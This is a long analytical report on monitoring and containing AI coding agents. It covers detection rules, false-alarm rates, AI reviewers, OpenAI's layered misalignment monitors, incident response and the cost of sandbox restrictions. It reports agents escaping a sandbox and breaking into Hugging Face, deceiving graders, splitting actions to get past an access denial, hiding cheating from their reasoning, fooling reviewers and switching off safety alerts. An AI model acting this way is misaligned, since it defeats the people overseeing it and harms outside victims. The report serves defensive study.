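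The same task can also produce different activity from one run to the next. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models and compared the commands, files and hosts in each run. For each kind of resource, they calculated each item's share of the run's activity, then divided the sum of the smaller shares by the sum of the larger ones, which gives 1 for identical proportions and 0 for nothing in common. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, three runs of the same task scored 0.60 on average, against 0.30 for sets that mixed in runs of a very different task. A baseline for each task would therefore help somewhat, but with a score of 0.60 it could still cause many false alarms. In the bibliography task, one run used curl 32 times and contacted three sites that the other two runs never used. All three runs passed the task's tests, but a baseline built from the other two would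 probably have flagged this one.

Changing the model also changes the pattern. In the same harness, the median task took 103 seconds with GPT-5.6 Terra and 413 seconds with GLM-5.3 Flash. Among the tasks solved in all three runs, agents using DeepSeek V4 Flash read the benchmark's grading files in six tasks, while agents using the other two models never did. The models come from three companies, so the comparison doesn't show how much a new version of one model would change the pattern. Harness updates can also alter the records. Elastic found that the data Cursor passes to its hooks changes between releases.

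One remedy is to keep separate baselines for different kinds of work. Chen and colleagues tried this with coding, research, operations and general office tasks. False alarms fell from 10 to 7 in 60 harmless runs, and attacks caught rose from 19 to 20 out of 23. That is a small gain for the extra work of maintaining four baselines.

### Prempti, Sysdig's rules and Elastic's hooks

Prempti is an experimental tool from the Falco project that checks tool calls before they run. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, a hook sends each call to Falco's rule engine, which returns one of three verdicts. "Allow" lets the call proceed, "deny" blocks it and gives the agent the reason, and "ask" leaves the decision to the developer. A monitor mode logs the verdicts without enforcing them. CNCF recommends starting in this mode so that a team can see what its agents access before it blocks anything.

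The default rules cover six areas: access outside the project folder, sensitive files, attempts to switch off the agent's sandbox, known attack patterns, tampering with tool servers and skills, and ways of making a change persist. One rule, for example, denies any command that downloads text and feeds it straight to a shell. In the project's demonstration, an agent tried to read and write in forbidden places, and Prempti blocked both attempts. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how often Prempti would catch an attack or interrupt legitimate work.

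Prempti's main gap, which CNCF acknowledges, is that it examines the tool call the agent declares but not the system calls that follow. The harness's own checks have the same gap. Prempti would have had little information to act on in the bibliography case, where the declared command only ran a script. CNCF says that Prempti is not a sandbox and recommends Falco's kernel monitoring for the system calls.

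Sysdig builds its commercial product on Falco and works at the system-call level. Its rules for agents look for four things:

- somebody installing a coding agent
- a program unrelated to the agent opening the folder that holds the agent's login and settings
- an agent reading sensitive files
- somebody starting an agent with its safety controls turned off

Hernández and Lo Prete chose these four patterns because monitoring for them can detect the result of an attack without identifying whether a poisoned file or a malicious tool server caused it. They describe the patterns as high-confidence and say that they tuned the rules on production systems. Carter (2026) claims in the product announcement, *Runtime security for AI coding agents*, that the rules distinguish normal use from risky or clearly malicious behaviour. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, with no detection or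 false alarm rates to support them. Some of the alerts indicate a risk rather than an attack. Developers often turn off an agent's approval prompts to save time, so an alert about that setting is accurate but does not show whether anyone is attacking.

Elastic's hooks don't block anything. The script approves every action before recording it, so a fault in the logging can't hold up a developer. In about two months, it logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 people. The log covers commands and file paths but leaves out prompts, replies and file contents, partly to protect staff privacy. Elastic counted a surprising number of tool servers in use, more than 300, and 86% of them had only one or two users each. The company gives no count of attacks found or false alarms, so its figures show what agents do but not how well the monitoring works.

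A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. During the rollout, Cursor read its hook settings only at start-up, so machines that had received the script recorded nothing until somebody restarted the editor, while the deployment system kept reporting success. Developers with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and the centrally distributed version doesn't cover personal Cursor accounts. Elastic therefore treats an active machine that has stopped sending events as a warning sign.

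### Elastic's macOS case

In July 2026, two separate searches led Elastic's researchers to the same Mac. One began with a domain with a bad reputation, and the other with behavioural alerts, including one from a rule that detects AI tools setting programs to restart themselves. Elastic then reconstructed several days of activity.

On 20 July, its software flagged tunnel and VPN programs on the machine as malicious. The next day, a Python script contacted an analytics service, and an ordinary system utility accessed a file in Claude Code's project memory. On 22 July, the number of programs started by AI tools rose sharply.

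In the main session, on 23 July, Claude Code ran in a mode that skips approval prompts. Shells started under it repeatedly requested a login page at a temporary public address until the page responded, then sent a username and password and downloaded spending figures. The session opened a Cloudflare tunnel, which gave a service on the laptop a public web address. It also installed LaunchAgents to keep the service and its tunnels running, including one that checked every minute. Elastic's rules flagged the unusual connections, the LaunchAgents and a search for related running programs, but no single rule covered the whole chain.

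Much of this looks like an intrusion. In one case Elastic examined, a program sent a password to an anonymous address, waited in a loop as malware does when it contacts its operator, and arranged to survive a restart. The same behaviour could also occur if a developer had asked Claude Code to put a dashboard of advertising costs online, test the login and keep the page available. Elastic concluded that the evidence fitted both explanations and did not choose between them. It advises analysts to keep such alerts at high severity and to write down both explanations.

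That is a reasonable judgement on this evidence, but it leaves the practical question open because the evidence doesn't show what the developer asked for. Asking the developer or reading the full trajectory could settle this, but Elastic's account mentions neither. Elastic's own Cursor logs would not have settled a similar case, since they leave out prompts. Even without an attack, an alert can be worth acting on. Here, even if the request was innocent, it resulted in a private dashboard on the public internet, with its password visible in the machine's process records.

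### Independent detection rates

There appears to be no independent test of the rules that Prempti or Sysdig ships. Two academic studies tested the Falco engine with rules written for those tests, and one compared it with other detectors.

| Study and detector | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bühler and colleagues: Falco with four groups of rules | 14 of 18 | 0 of 32 |
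| Chen and colleagues: Falco with a rule for changes to the agent's own files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| Chen and colleagues: AIDE, which compares files before and after a run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Chen and colleagues: STIDE, which flags new groups of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Chen and colleagues: size and timing, with a baseline for each kind of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Chen and colleagues: a small decision tree | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

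The two Falco results differ so much because the attacks differ. Most attacks in the first study crossed a clear boundary, for example by contacting an unlisted server or destroying files outside the workspace. In all four misses, the attack altered Git settings inside the workspace. Chen and colleagues studied only changes to files that the agent sometimes has good reason to change. Their Falco rule could detect these changes but could not distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones. It flagged 21 of the 32 harmless runs that changed such files and none of the 28 that did not.

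STIDE caught every attack by flagging nearly everything. The last two detectors raised fewer false alarms, but they could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks, because the other 32 did not involve the kind of file change they measure. The decision tree caught 15 of the 55 attacks, or 27%.

Both studies are small. Bühler and colleagues used five attacks, one from each of five categories, and ran each five times. In seven of those 25 runs, the agent never carried out the attack. There is even less evidence for the systems that trace events back to model messages. Zheng and colleagues report detecting one prompt injection, and Bao and colleagues report tracing two attacks. Neither paper gives a detection rate.

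*ADR* (2026) gives figures from a detection system in everyday use at a company. Of the alerts that reached human analysts, 34% were genuine, most often because an agent had exposed a password or key. Another 17% were real but not malicious, and came mainly from the company's own security testers. The remaining 49% were false alarms, many of them from long sessions on large code bases. These percentages do not show how many harmful sessions the system missed.

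### Ten harmful calls in a million

Even a detector that looks accurate can overwhelm analysts with false alarms when harmful calls are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a week, of which 10 are harmful, and its detector catches 90% of the harmful calls but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the volume is realistic, since Elastic's hooks logged about 1.5 million events a week.

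The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful calls. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Analysts therefore receive about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred involves a harmful call.

| False alarm rate | True alerts a week | False alerts a week | Share of alerts that are real | Time to review, at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
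| 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% | about an hour and a half |

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewing the alerts would take two people full time, and they would dismiss more than a hundred false alarms for each real alert. At 0.001%, one person could review them all in a morning. Catching all 10 harmful calls instead of 9 would make almost no difference to this workload. Once a detector catches most attacks, lowering the false alarm rate usually helps analysts more than raising the detection rate.

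Requiring two warning signs, as the sequence rule does, can sharply lower the false-alarm rate. If one harmless session in 1,000 shows each sign and the signs are unrelated, only one in a million shows both. But the signs are often related. For example, an agent deploying a new service for a developer has reason to both read a key and contact a new server. The improvement will therefore be smaller, and a team has to measure it.

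The published tests are far too small to establish a rate as low as 0.001%. They also measure false alarms per run, not per call. If each session has 100 calls, the company has 10,000 sessions a week. At the decision tree's rate of 3 false alarms in 60 runs, about 500 of those sessions would be flagged. Real sessions may change the agent's own files less often than those test runs did, which would reduce the number. Even the result of no false alarms in 32 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, or 900 sessions a week.

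To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.001% per call, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless calls with no false alarms. A company with a million calls a week could collect that many in just over two days by running new rules in a monitor mode like Prempti's and checking every alert.

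## Can AI reviewers spot misbehaviour in time for people to act?

In the macOS case, Elastic's analysts did not have the developer's request, which the trajectory usually contains. An AI reviewer is a second language model that reads the trajectory and flags actions that do not fit the request. It can raise an alert within minutes, but people still have to take it seriously and stop the work.

### Judging an action against the request

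Suppose an agent deletes 300 files from a project. The process log shows the command, the account and the time, but it looks the same whether the developer asked the agent to clear out old reports or to correct a spelling mistake. An AI reviewer can compare the command with the request to check whether the deletion was part of the task. It can also compare the agent's final message with its actions, and so catch an agent that reports a passing test suite after deleting the test that failed.

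Much of a reviewer's evidence comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often openly state a plan to cheat, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model can find these passages.

A reviewer can judge only what the trajectory contains. The one from the bibliography attack did not show the script uploading the private keys.

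A reviewer may also accept the agent's own justification. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used AI models to analyse the transcripts of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he called "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR's models were similar to the ones that carried out the attack, so the same arguments may have worked on both. A weaker reviewer may not be safer. Anthropic reviews its internal agents with less capable models, and METR found in March 2026 that very basic manipulation could fool these reviewers, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026).

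### Five months of OpenAI's own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff use. These agents can access some company systems and read the code for the safeguards meant to contain them. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviewed each session's full history, including the messages, the chain of thought, and every tool call and its output. The model assigned a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. Staff saw only the sessions it flagged, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they read.

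The system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, or six or seven a day, which is few enough for people to read them all. Many of these came from staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps so that no single step looked wrong, then settled on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour. After OpenAI rewrote them, similar cases became less frequent but did not stop.

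These results don't measure how many cases the reviewer missed. A reviewer that catches 90% of 1,100 bad sessions and one that catches 10% of 10,000 would both raise about 1,000 alerts. OpenAI reports that its reviewer flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. The reviewer also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI concedes that the test is easier than real use in several respects and that it cannot yet measure the miss rate on real traffic with confidence. The alert counts help to show the workload and the kinds of misbehaviour that occur, but they are weak evidence that serious misbehaviour was absent.

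### Four layers and a person

Diario TI (2026) reports that the July break-in began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* summarises Reuters reporting that models under evaluation ran on a separate system, unmonitored by default, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

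OpenAI published its expanded design on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The design widely applies checks that need little computing power and uses more on the cases that look suspicious. The details below come from NDTV Profit.

| Layer | What it examines | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Monitored work, except frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic |
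| Model reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Whatever the probes flag, a random 5% of the rest, and all the work that skips the probes |
| Investigating agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of its task | Whatever the reviewer flags |
| Automated investigation | Network logs, system telemetry and earlier incidents | Flagged cases from sensitive work, including evaluations and internal Codex use |
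| Human responders | The evidence and the affected systems | Cases that the security investigator considers urgent |

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes as it works, instead of the text it produces. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts extra false alarms. Internal Codex traffic goes straight to the model reviewer, as does traffic from frontier reinforcement learning, which trains the most capable models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success. OpenAI attributes this choice to the sensitivity of the probes.

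The random 5% sample is meant to catch behaviour that the probes miss. If a kind of misbehaviour occurs once and the probes miss it, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If it occurs in 50 separate sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The sample will therefore probably expose a recurring blind spot but miss a single serious event. Anthropic samples some of its traffic at 0.2%, which would give about a 10% chance over the same 50 sessions. Diario TI reports that this traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models broke into real companies.

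The investigating agent comes in two versions. The security investigator looks for events that may need someone to intervene, such as a sandbox escape. The alignment investigator collects behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Both can run code in an isolated environment to test what they find. The automated investigation then compares the transcript with external records.

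OpenAI has not published detection rates for the system. It reports that reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on the related Terra and Luna models. Part of the difference is because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol.

### When the reviewer runs and whom it can wake

A review at the end of each turn, when the agent hands control back to the user, can come too late because one turn can last for hours. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's earlier monitoring for three weeks in July and August and found that it started only when a turn ended, so an agent that kept working could put off its review indefinitely. The monitor also did not run when an agent condensed a long history into a summary to free up space. As a result, about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed, Diario TI reports.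 In March, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside its coverage. The two figures cover different months and different kinds of gap, but they show why a company's own coverage figure needs an outside check.

OpenAI says it has fixed most of these faults. For frontier training and internal Codex traffic, the reviewer now runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. METR and Redwood have not assessed these changes. They described their test as a pilot in which OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential.

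When paging (an urgent call to whoever is on duty) is on, OpenAI's high-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. But OpenAI can't keep paging on at all hours because false alarms far outnumber real alerts when harm is rare. According to Diario TI, only alerts from frontier training can page staff at night. Other alerts page staff only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic.

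A version of the system also covers some outside customers' use of OpenAI's most capable models. It can pause a conversation and alert the customer's security team, but it does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's own staff. A company running such agents therefore needs its own people to respond to the alerts.

### Keeping the reasoning honest

Using a reviewer to lower the reward whenever it finds misbehaviour during training can make misbehaviour harder to detect. OpenAI found in 2025 that when training penalised models for thinking about cheating, most of the cheating continued, but the models stopped writing down their intention, which was the evidence the reviewer relied on.

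OpenAI now runs these monitors separately from training. When a training example triggers a monitor, the example keeps its reward and stays in the training data, so training doesn't reward the model for hiding its reasoning from the monitor. Training also doesn't have to wait for an investigation. But a successful cheat keeps its reward too, and OpenAI found that such rewards had reinforced a habit of probing the environment in the model behind the July attack. OpenAI's August plan includes separate reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour. It is not yet known whether they can do this without also teaching concealment.

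The agents in the July incident reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the automated graders. OpenAI reports that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals, so future agents may be less explicit. A monitor that also checks tool calls and network logs will be less affected if the reasoning becomes unreliable.

### Alerts and responses in 2026

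OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team noticed the agents' message board and forbidden internet access | Agents continued to misuse the package proxy |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports | Responders traced it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
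| 5 July | A monitoring alert followed the package proxy's failure | Responders found the compromise, took the proxy offline and revoked the agents' credentials; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and linked its agents to the break-in the next day |
| September | An AI monitor flagged a training agent's internet access within 15 minutes | A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning |

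On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders found that agents were using the proxy as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Detection had worked, but the decision that followed was wrong, and the run continued. OpenAI reports that after the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the message board. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote the company's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

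The alert on 19 July came six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI's responders linked the agents to the break-in when they found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from the agents' outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

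### What the replay can and cannot establish

OpenAI later ran its new monitors on the recorded behaviour from July. In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to interrupt them.

The replay is OpenAI's reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check of it. OpenAI designed the current monitors after studying this incident, so the replay is an easier test than a new kind of attack would be. The margin of about 30 hours also depends on the starting point. It fits the escape on 9 July better than the agents' first contact with the public internet, which OpenAI's chronology places early on 8 July, about three days before the break-in.

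A replay also cannot test how people would have responded. An early alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the run. The agents escaped during an evaluation, and under the October arrangement an alert from an evaluation does not wake anyone. Staff would see a weekday-night alert the next morning, well within 30 hours, but an alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday. The June and July alerts in the table all fell on a Saturday or Sunday.

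The September DNS escape is better evidence because the monitor worked on a live run. Business Today reports that the responder could investigate while training was still under way. The sequence from escape to human review took at most about 18 minutes. But this is only one case, and OpenAI's account would not include an escape that the monitors missed.

### Reviewing a session or checking an action

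Eighteen minutes is fast enough for some attacks but far too slow for others. The agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters, so a response in the first half-hour could have prevented most of the damage. But bots in the Stony Brook experiment typically tried leaked Amazon keys in under a minute. Once an agent has sent out a key, a later review can only alert the team to replace it.

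To prevent such a loss, the harness has to hold the tool call until a check is complete. Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. The July evaluations ran without this mode, but in preliminary experiments OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs it tested. The result is encouraging, but people will soon switch off a check that interrupts too much ordinary work, and OpenAI's report gives no false alarm rate.

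A reviewer that checks each action before it happens has less information than one that reviews the whole session. The agent in the March case split its work into harmless-looking steps, and a reviewer that considered each step alone would probably have approved them all. Giving the reviewer the earlier steps helps, but the reviewer still cannot see the later ones.

A sensible system checks the few irreversible actions, such as publishing a package, deleting stored data or sending files to a new destination, before they happen. Edits inside a disposable workspace can be reviewed later, because the team can discard them. An automatic pause suits the cases in between, because the team can resume a run that turns out to be harmless. Some critical alerts in OpenAI's system already pause the affected workload while the investigation continues.

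### Stop the run, revoke the keys, close the segment, keep the evidence

The team should pause the agent's machine first. Pausing stops further damage and preserves any evidence in the machine's memory and temporary files, which deleting it would destroy. Stopping one run may not be enough if other runs use the same model or share its notes. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after investigating the 19 July alert, then blocked the evaluation from starting anywhere. But staff did not report that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models until 23 July, and they found one more version still running on 29 July. A company needs a current list of where its agents run before it can stop them all. According to its *Safety* news page, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, on 9 November.

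Responders should next revoke every key the agent could have read, as well as those it was supposed to use. A credential broker makes this easier because the team can cut off the agent's approved keys in one place. Responders must also replace any signing key that an intruder could use to create new logins. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, but that alone would not have kept out agents with a stolen signing key.

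Closing the segment means blocking its outbound traffic and its routes to neighbouring systems. OpenAI initially blocked all outbound access from the affected research workloads, deleted private links to its web cache and prevented anyone from creating new public entry points. It also disabled 311 proxy repositories that agents had used for messages.

Before rebuilding anything, responders should copy the trajectories, network logs and disk contents to storage that the agents cannot reach. OpenAI preserved the proxy's storage when it took the proxy offline on 5 July. Saved files later linked its investigation to Hugging Face's, which shows that evidence can matter as much to an outside victim as to the company that collects it. If the files contain another organisation's keys, the team should warn that organisation immediately, even without a complete account of what happened.

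### Who can stop the work?

The person who receives the alert needs authority to pause the run immediately. If an engineer has to find a research director at two in the morning, an alert that arrives within 15 minutes may not lead to a pause for six hours. The researcher in charge of the run should not have a veto, because they have the most to lose from an interruption and are likely to believe an innocent explanation.

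Under OpenAI's August plan, paged responders can end an experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The default was the opposite on 27 June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would close much of the gap left by the paging hours if it also covers evaluations.

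The plan is meant to specify who may isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The rule for restarting should be stricter than the rule for pausing, because an unnecessary pause wastes some computing time and frustrates a researcher, while a premature restart can repeat the incident. This happened when evaluations resumed on 7 July and agents were back on the internet within a day.

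OpenAI has shown that it can stop work when staff recognise a problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that flags raised during training now inform decisions on whether to continue or modify a run. Someone must still make those decisions, and a smaller company can write down in advance who makes them for each kind of agent, with a deputy for nights and holidays.

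### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal monitoring while doing ordinary coding work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). A team therefore needs to enforce monitoring where the agent cannot change it.

That rule also covers how monitoring is switched on and where records are kept. METR and Redwood found that information supplied by the client program, on the user's side of the connection, could switch off OpenAI's monitoring of new agents. The server that handles the model's requests should instead control whether a session is monitored. Records should go straight to storage that the agent's account cannot edit. In the July runs, agents sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed altered the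 logs that its monitors read.

Alert rules are harder to protect because maintaining them is programming work, which a company may well give to a coding agent. The agent can propose a change to a rule, but a person who did not assign the task should approve the change before it takes effect.

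## What do these controls cost developers and agents?

Restrictions hinder uncompromised agents as well as hijacked ones, and the people who work with agents have to answer prompts, wait for access and explain false alarms. The best measurements are of the effects on agents. Davidovich and colleagues built Boundary-Bench, whose egress proxy appears above, to measure how much a security policy lowers an agent's success and raises its cost.

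### Twelve agents under three policies

Twelve pairs of a model and a harness, such as GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex, each tried the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 runs. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a public set of programming and system-administration problems for agents that work at the command line.

| Policy | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
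| Open | Run as root (the administrator account), write anywhere and contact any address |
| Non-root | Run as an ordinary user, with no added limits on files or outside sites |
| Strictest | Run as an ordinary user with no way to gain privileges, write only to its workspace and a few temporary and settings folders, and contact only listed domains |

Compared with the open policy, the strictest policy lowered the success rates of all 12 pairs of model and agent by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised their model costs by 16.0% to 167.3%. The pair with the smallest drop in success, Grok 4.5 with Grok Build, also had the largest rise in cost. Luna with Codex had the smallest rise in cost, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points. With three attempts per task, small differences between pairs may be chance.

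Seven of the 89 tasks are impossible under the strictest policy. Six require the agent to write to a protected system folder, and one needs a file from a blocked site. Davidovich and colleagues showed that the other 82 are solvable: for each one, they found or wrote a solution that works within the rules. The table gives the results for those 82, averaged over all 12 pairs.

| Outcome | Open | Non-root | Strictest |
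|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Success fell by 7.4 points in total, including 5.6 points when the agents lost root rights, before any allowlist applied. Many of the tasks normally begin with installing software for the whole machine, which an ordinary user can't do.

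### Why the network's share is unknown

The experiment can't show how much of the remaining 1.8 points is due to the network limits, because the last step adds the allowlist, makes the system folders read-only and tightens privileges all at once. The difference is also small compared with the noise. Four of the 12 pairs did slightly better under the strictest policy than under the non-root one, probably by chance.

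The order of the steps also affects each control's measured effect. Suppose a task needs both a system-wide installation and a file from a site that isn't on the allowlist. If the agent already fails because it lacks root rights, restricting the network adds no new failure, so the allowlist appears to have less effect than if it had been added first. Boundary-Bench has no condition that isolates the allowlist's effect, which would require running the agents as root, with writable folders and the allowlist as the only restriction.

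The strictest policy broke the benchmark's own solution for 32 of the 82 solvable tasks. By the paper's list of causes, network limits contributed to 17 of these failures, 6 on their own and 11 together with file or privilege limits. File or privilege limits alone caused the other 15. Agents also met network refusals more often than any other kind. Of the 2,051 runs with complete logs, 500 included a network refusal, 283 a privilege refusal and 158 a file refusal. Runs with a network refusal averaged 10.5 of them, but package installers retry automatically, so this count overstates how often agents chose to try again. A run that included a refusal didn't necessarily fail because of it.

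### Agents build workarounds

Agents seldom give up when a request is refused, so early stops barely change in the table. They look for another way to finish, then either run out of time or produce a solution that fails the final check. Timeouts made up about 59% of the extra failures and wrong solutions about 37%.

Davidovich and colleagues ran Luna with Codex on two tasks, 100 times per task under the open policy and 100 times per task under the strictest. The success rate stayed at about 84% on the first task, building the CompCert C compiler, but fell from 90% to 29% on the second, training an image classifier. The median cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks. They read all 200 restricted runs and attributed the increase almost entirely to workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source code or finding substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

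Even successful runs took 13% longer under the strictest policy and used 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. These figures compare successful runs by the same pair on the same task.

In some failed runs, the agent finished the work but put it in the wrong place. One task requires the agent to install a statistics package for the language R and run an analysis. Nearly every run under the strictest policy got the right numbers, but each agent had put the package in a folder that only its own script searched. The final check opened a new R session, could not find the package, and failed all 36 runs. A colleague who tried to use the agent's code would have had the same problem. In other cases, the check was too narrow. For a task that builds the database program SQLite, success under the strictest policy rose from 0% to 80.6% once the check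 also covered the agent's workspace. The range of losses for the full 89 tasks is slightly overstated because it comes from the original checks.

Clearer error messages than Boundary-Bench's bare refusals might recover part of the loss. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that Cursor's agents kept repeating blocked commands without asking for more access. Cursor then changed the output to show which limit had blocked the command and, in some cases, to suggest requesting wider permissions. Haugland reports that scores on Cursor's internal tests improved significantly, but gives no figures. A hostile program can read the same messages, but it could usually work out the policy anyway by trying a few destinations.

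### Testing a known solution predicts the trouble

Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a reference solution, a script known to work in the open environment. Davidovich and colleagues ran all of these scripts under the strictest policy before looking at the agents' results. The scripts failed on 32 of the 82 solvable tasks.

On the 50 tasks where the script worked, the agents' success rate fell from 73.8% in the open environment to 71.8%, a change too small to distinguish from noise, and their average cost rose to 1.14 times what it was in the open environment. On the other 32 tasks, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and average cost rose to 2.59 times the open-environment figure. Those 32 tasks account for 83.5% of the extra failures. They were not much harder to begin with, since agents succeeded on them nearly as often as on the other 50 in the open environment.

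The test costs little to run because it needs no model. A company could do something similar by taking a few dozen recently finished changes and repeating their installation, build and test steps inside the proposed boundary. Where a step fails, agents will probably struggle with similar work. The prediction is good but imperfect, because an agent may not follow the same route as the script. Many Terminal-Bench tasks also involve setting up a machine from scratch, so a team whose environments already contain the right compilers and libraries would probably lose less.

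### The price of a solved task

The rise in an agent's bill understates the cost of a policy, because the agent also solves fewer tasks. The cost per solved task accounts for both. In the open environment, Luna with Codex spent $13.28 on one pass through the 89 tasks and solved 64 (71.9%), or $0.21 per solved task. Under the strictest policy, it spent $15.41 and solved 48 (53.9%), or $0.32 per solved task.

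| Model and harness | Open: cost of a pass | Open: cost per solved task | Strictest: cost of a pass | Strictest: cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | $13.28 | $0.21 | $15.41 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | $45.59 | $0.61 | $58.88 | $0.89 |
| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | $46.20 | $0.63 | $123.49 | $1.85 |

Luna's bill rose by only 16%, but its cost per solved task rose by 55%. Grok's cost per solved task nearly tripled. In the open environment, Sol and Grok have similar prices and success rates (83.9% and 82.0%). Under the strictest policy, they still solve about the same number of tasks, but each solved task costs twice as much with Grok as with Sol. A company choosing between them from an ordinary leaderboard would not see this difference in cost.

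Much of Grok's extra spending was wasted on seven impossible tasks. Under the strictest policy, a pass cost $123.49, with $75.64 spent on the 82 solvable tasks and about $48 on the impossible ones. Those seven had cost $1.28 in the open environment. A spending limit per task would have saved most of the $48, but it would also have cut off some long runs that were about to succeed.

A more expensive agent can be the better buy. Under the strictest policy, Sol costs about $43 more per pass than Luna and solves 18 more tasks, or roughly $2.40 per extra task. A few minutes of a developer's time on a failed task costs as much. All these figures come from one benchmark, one effort setting and the prices at the time, so they illustrate the calculation better than they predict what a given team would pay.

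### What happens when people approve everything

Many harnesses ask the developer for approval before running a command. When people answer too many of these prompts, they pay less attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts and that fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's launch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later approval rate of 97%.

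A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless. Comparing commands with plans is more informative. The same users reject only 3% of individual commands but 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently do push back when they can judge what they are shown.

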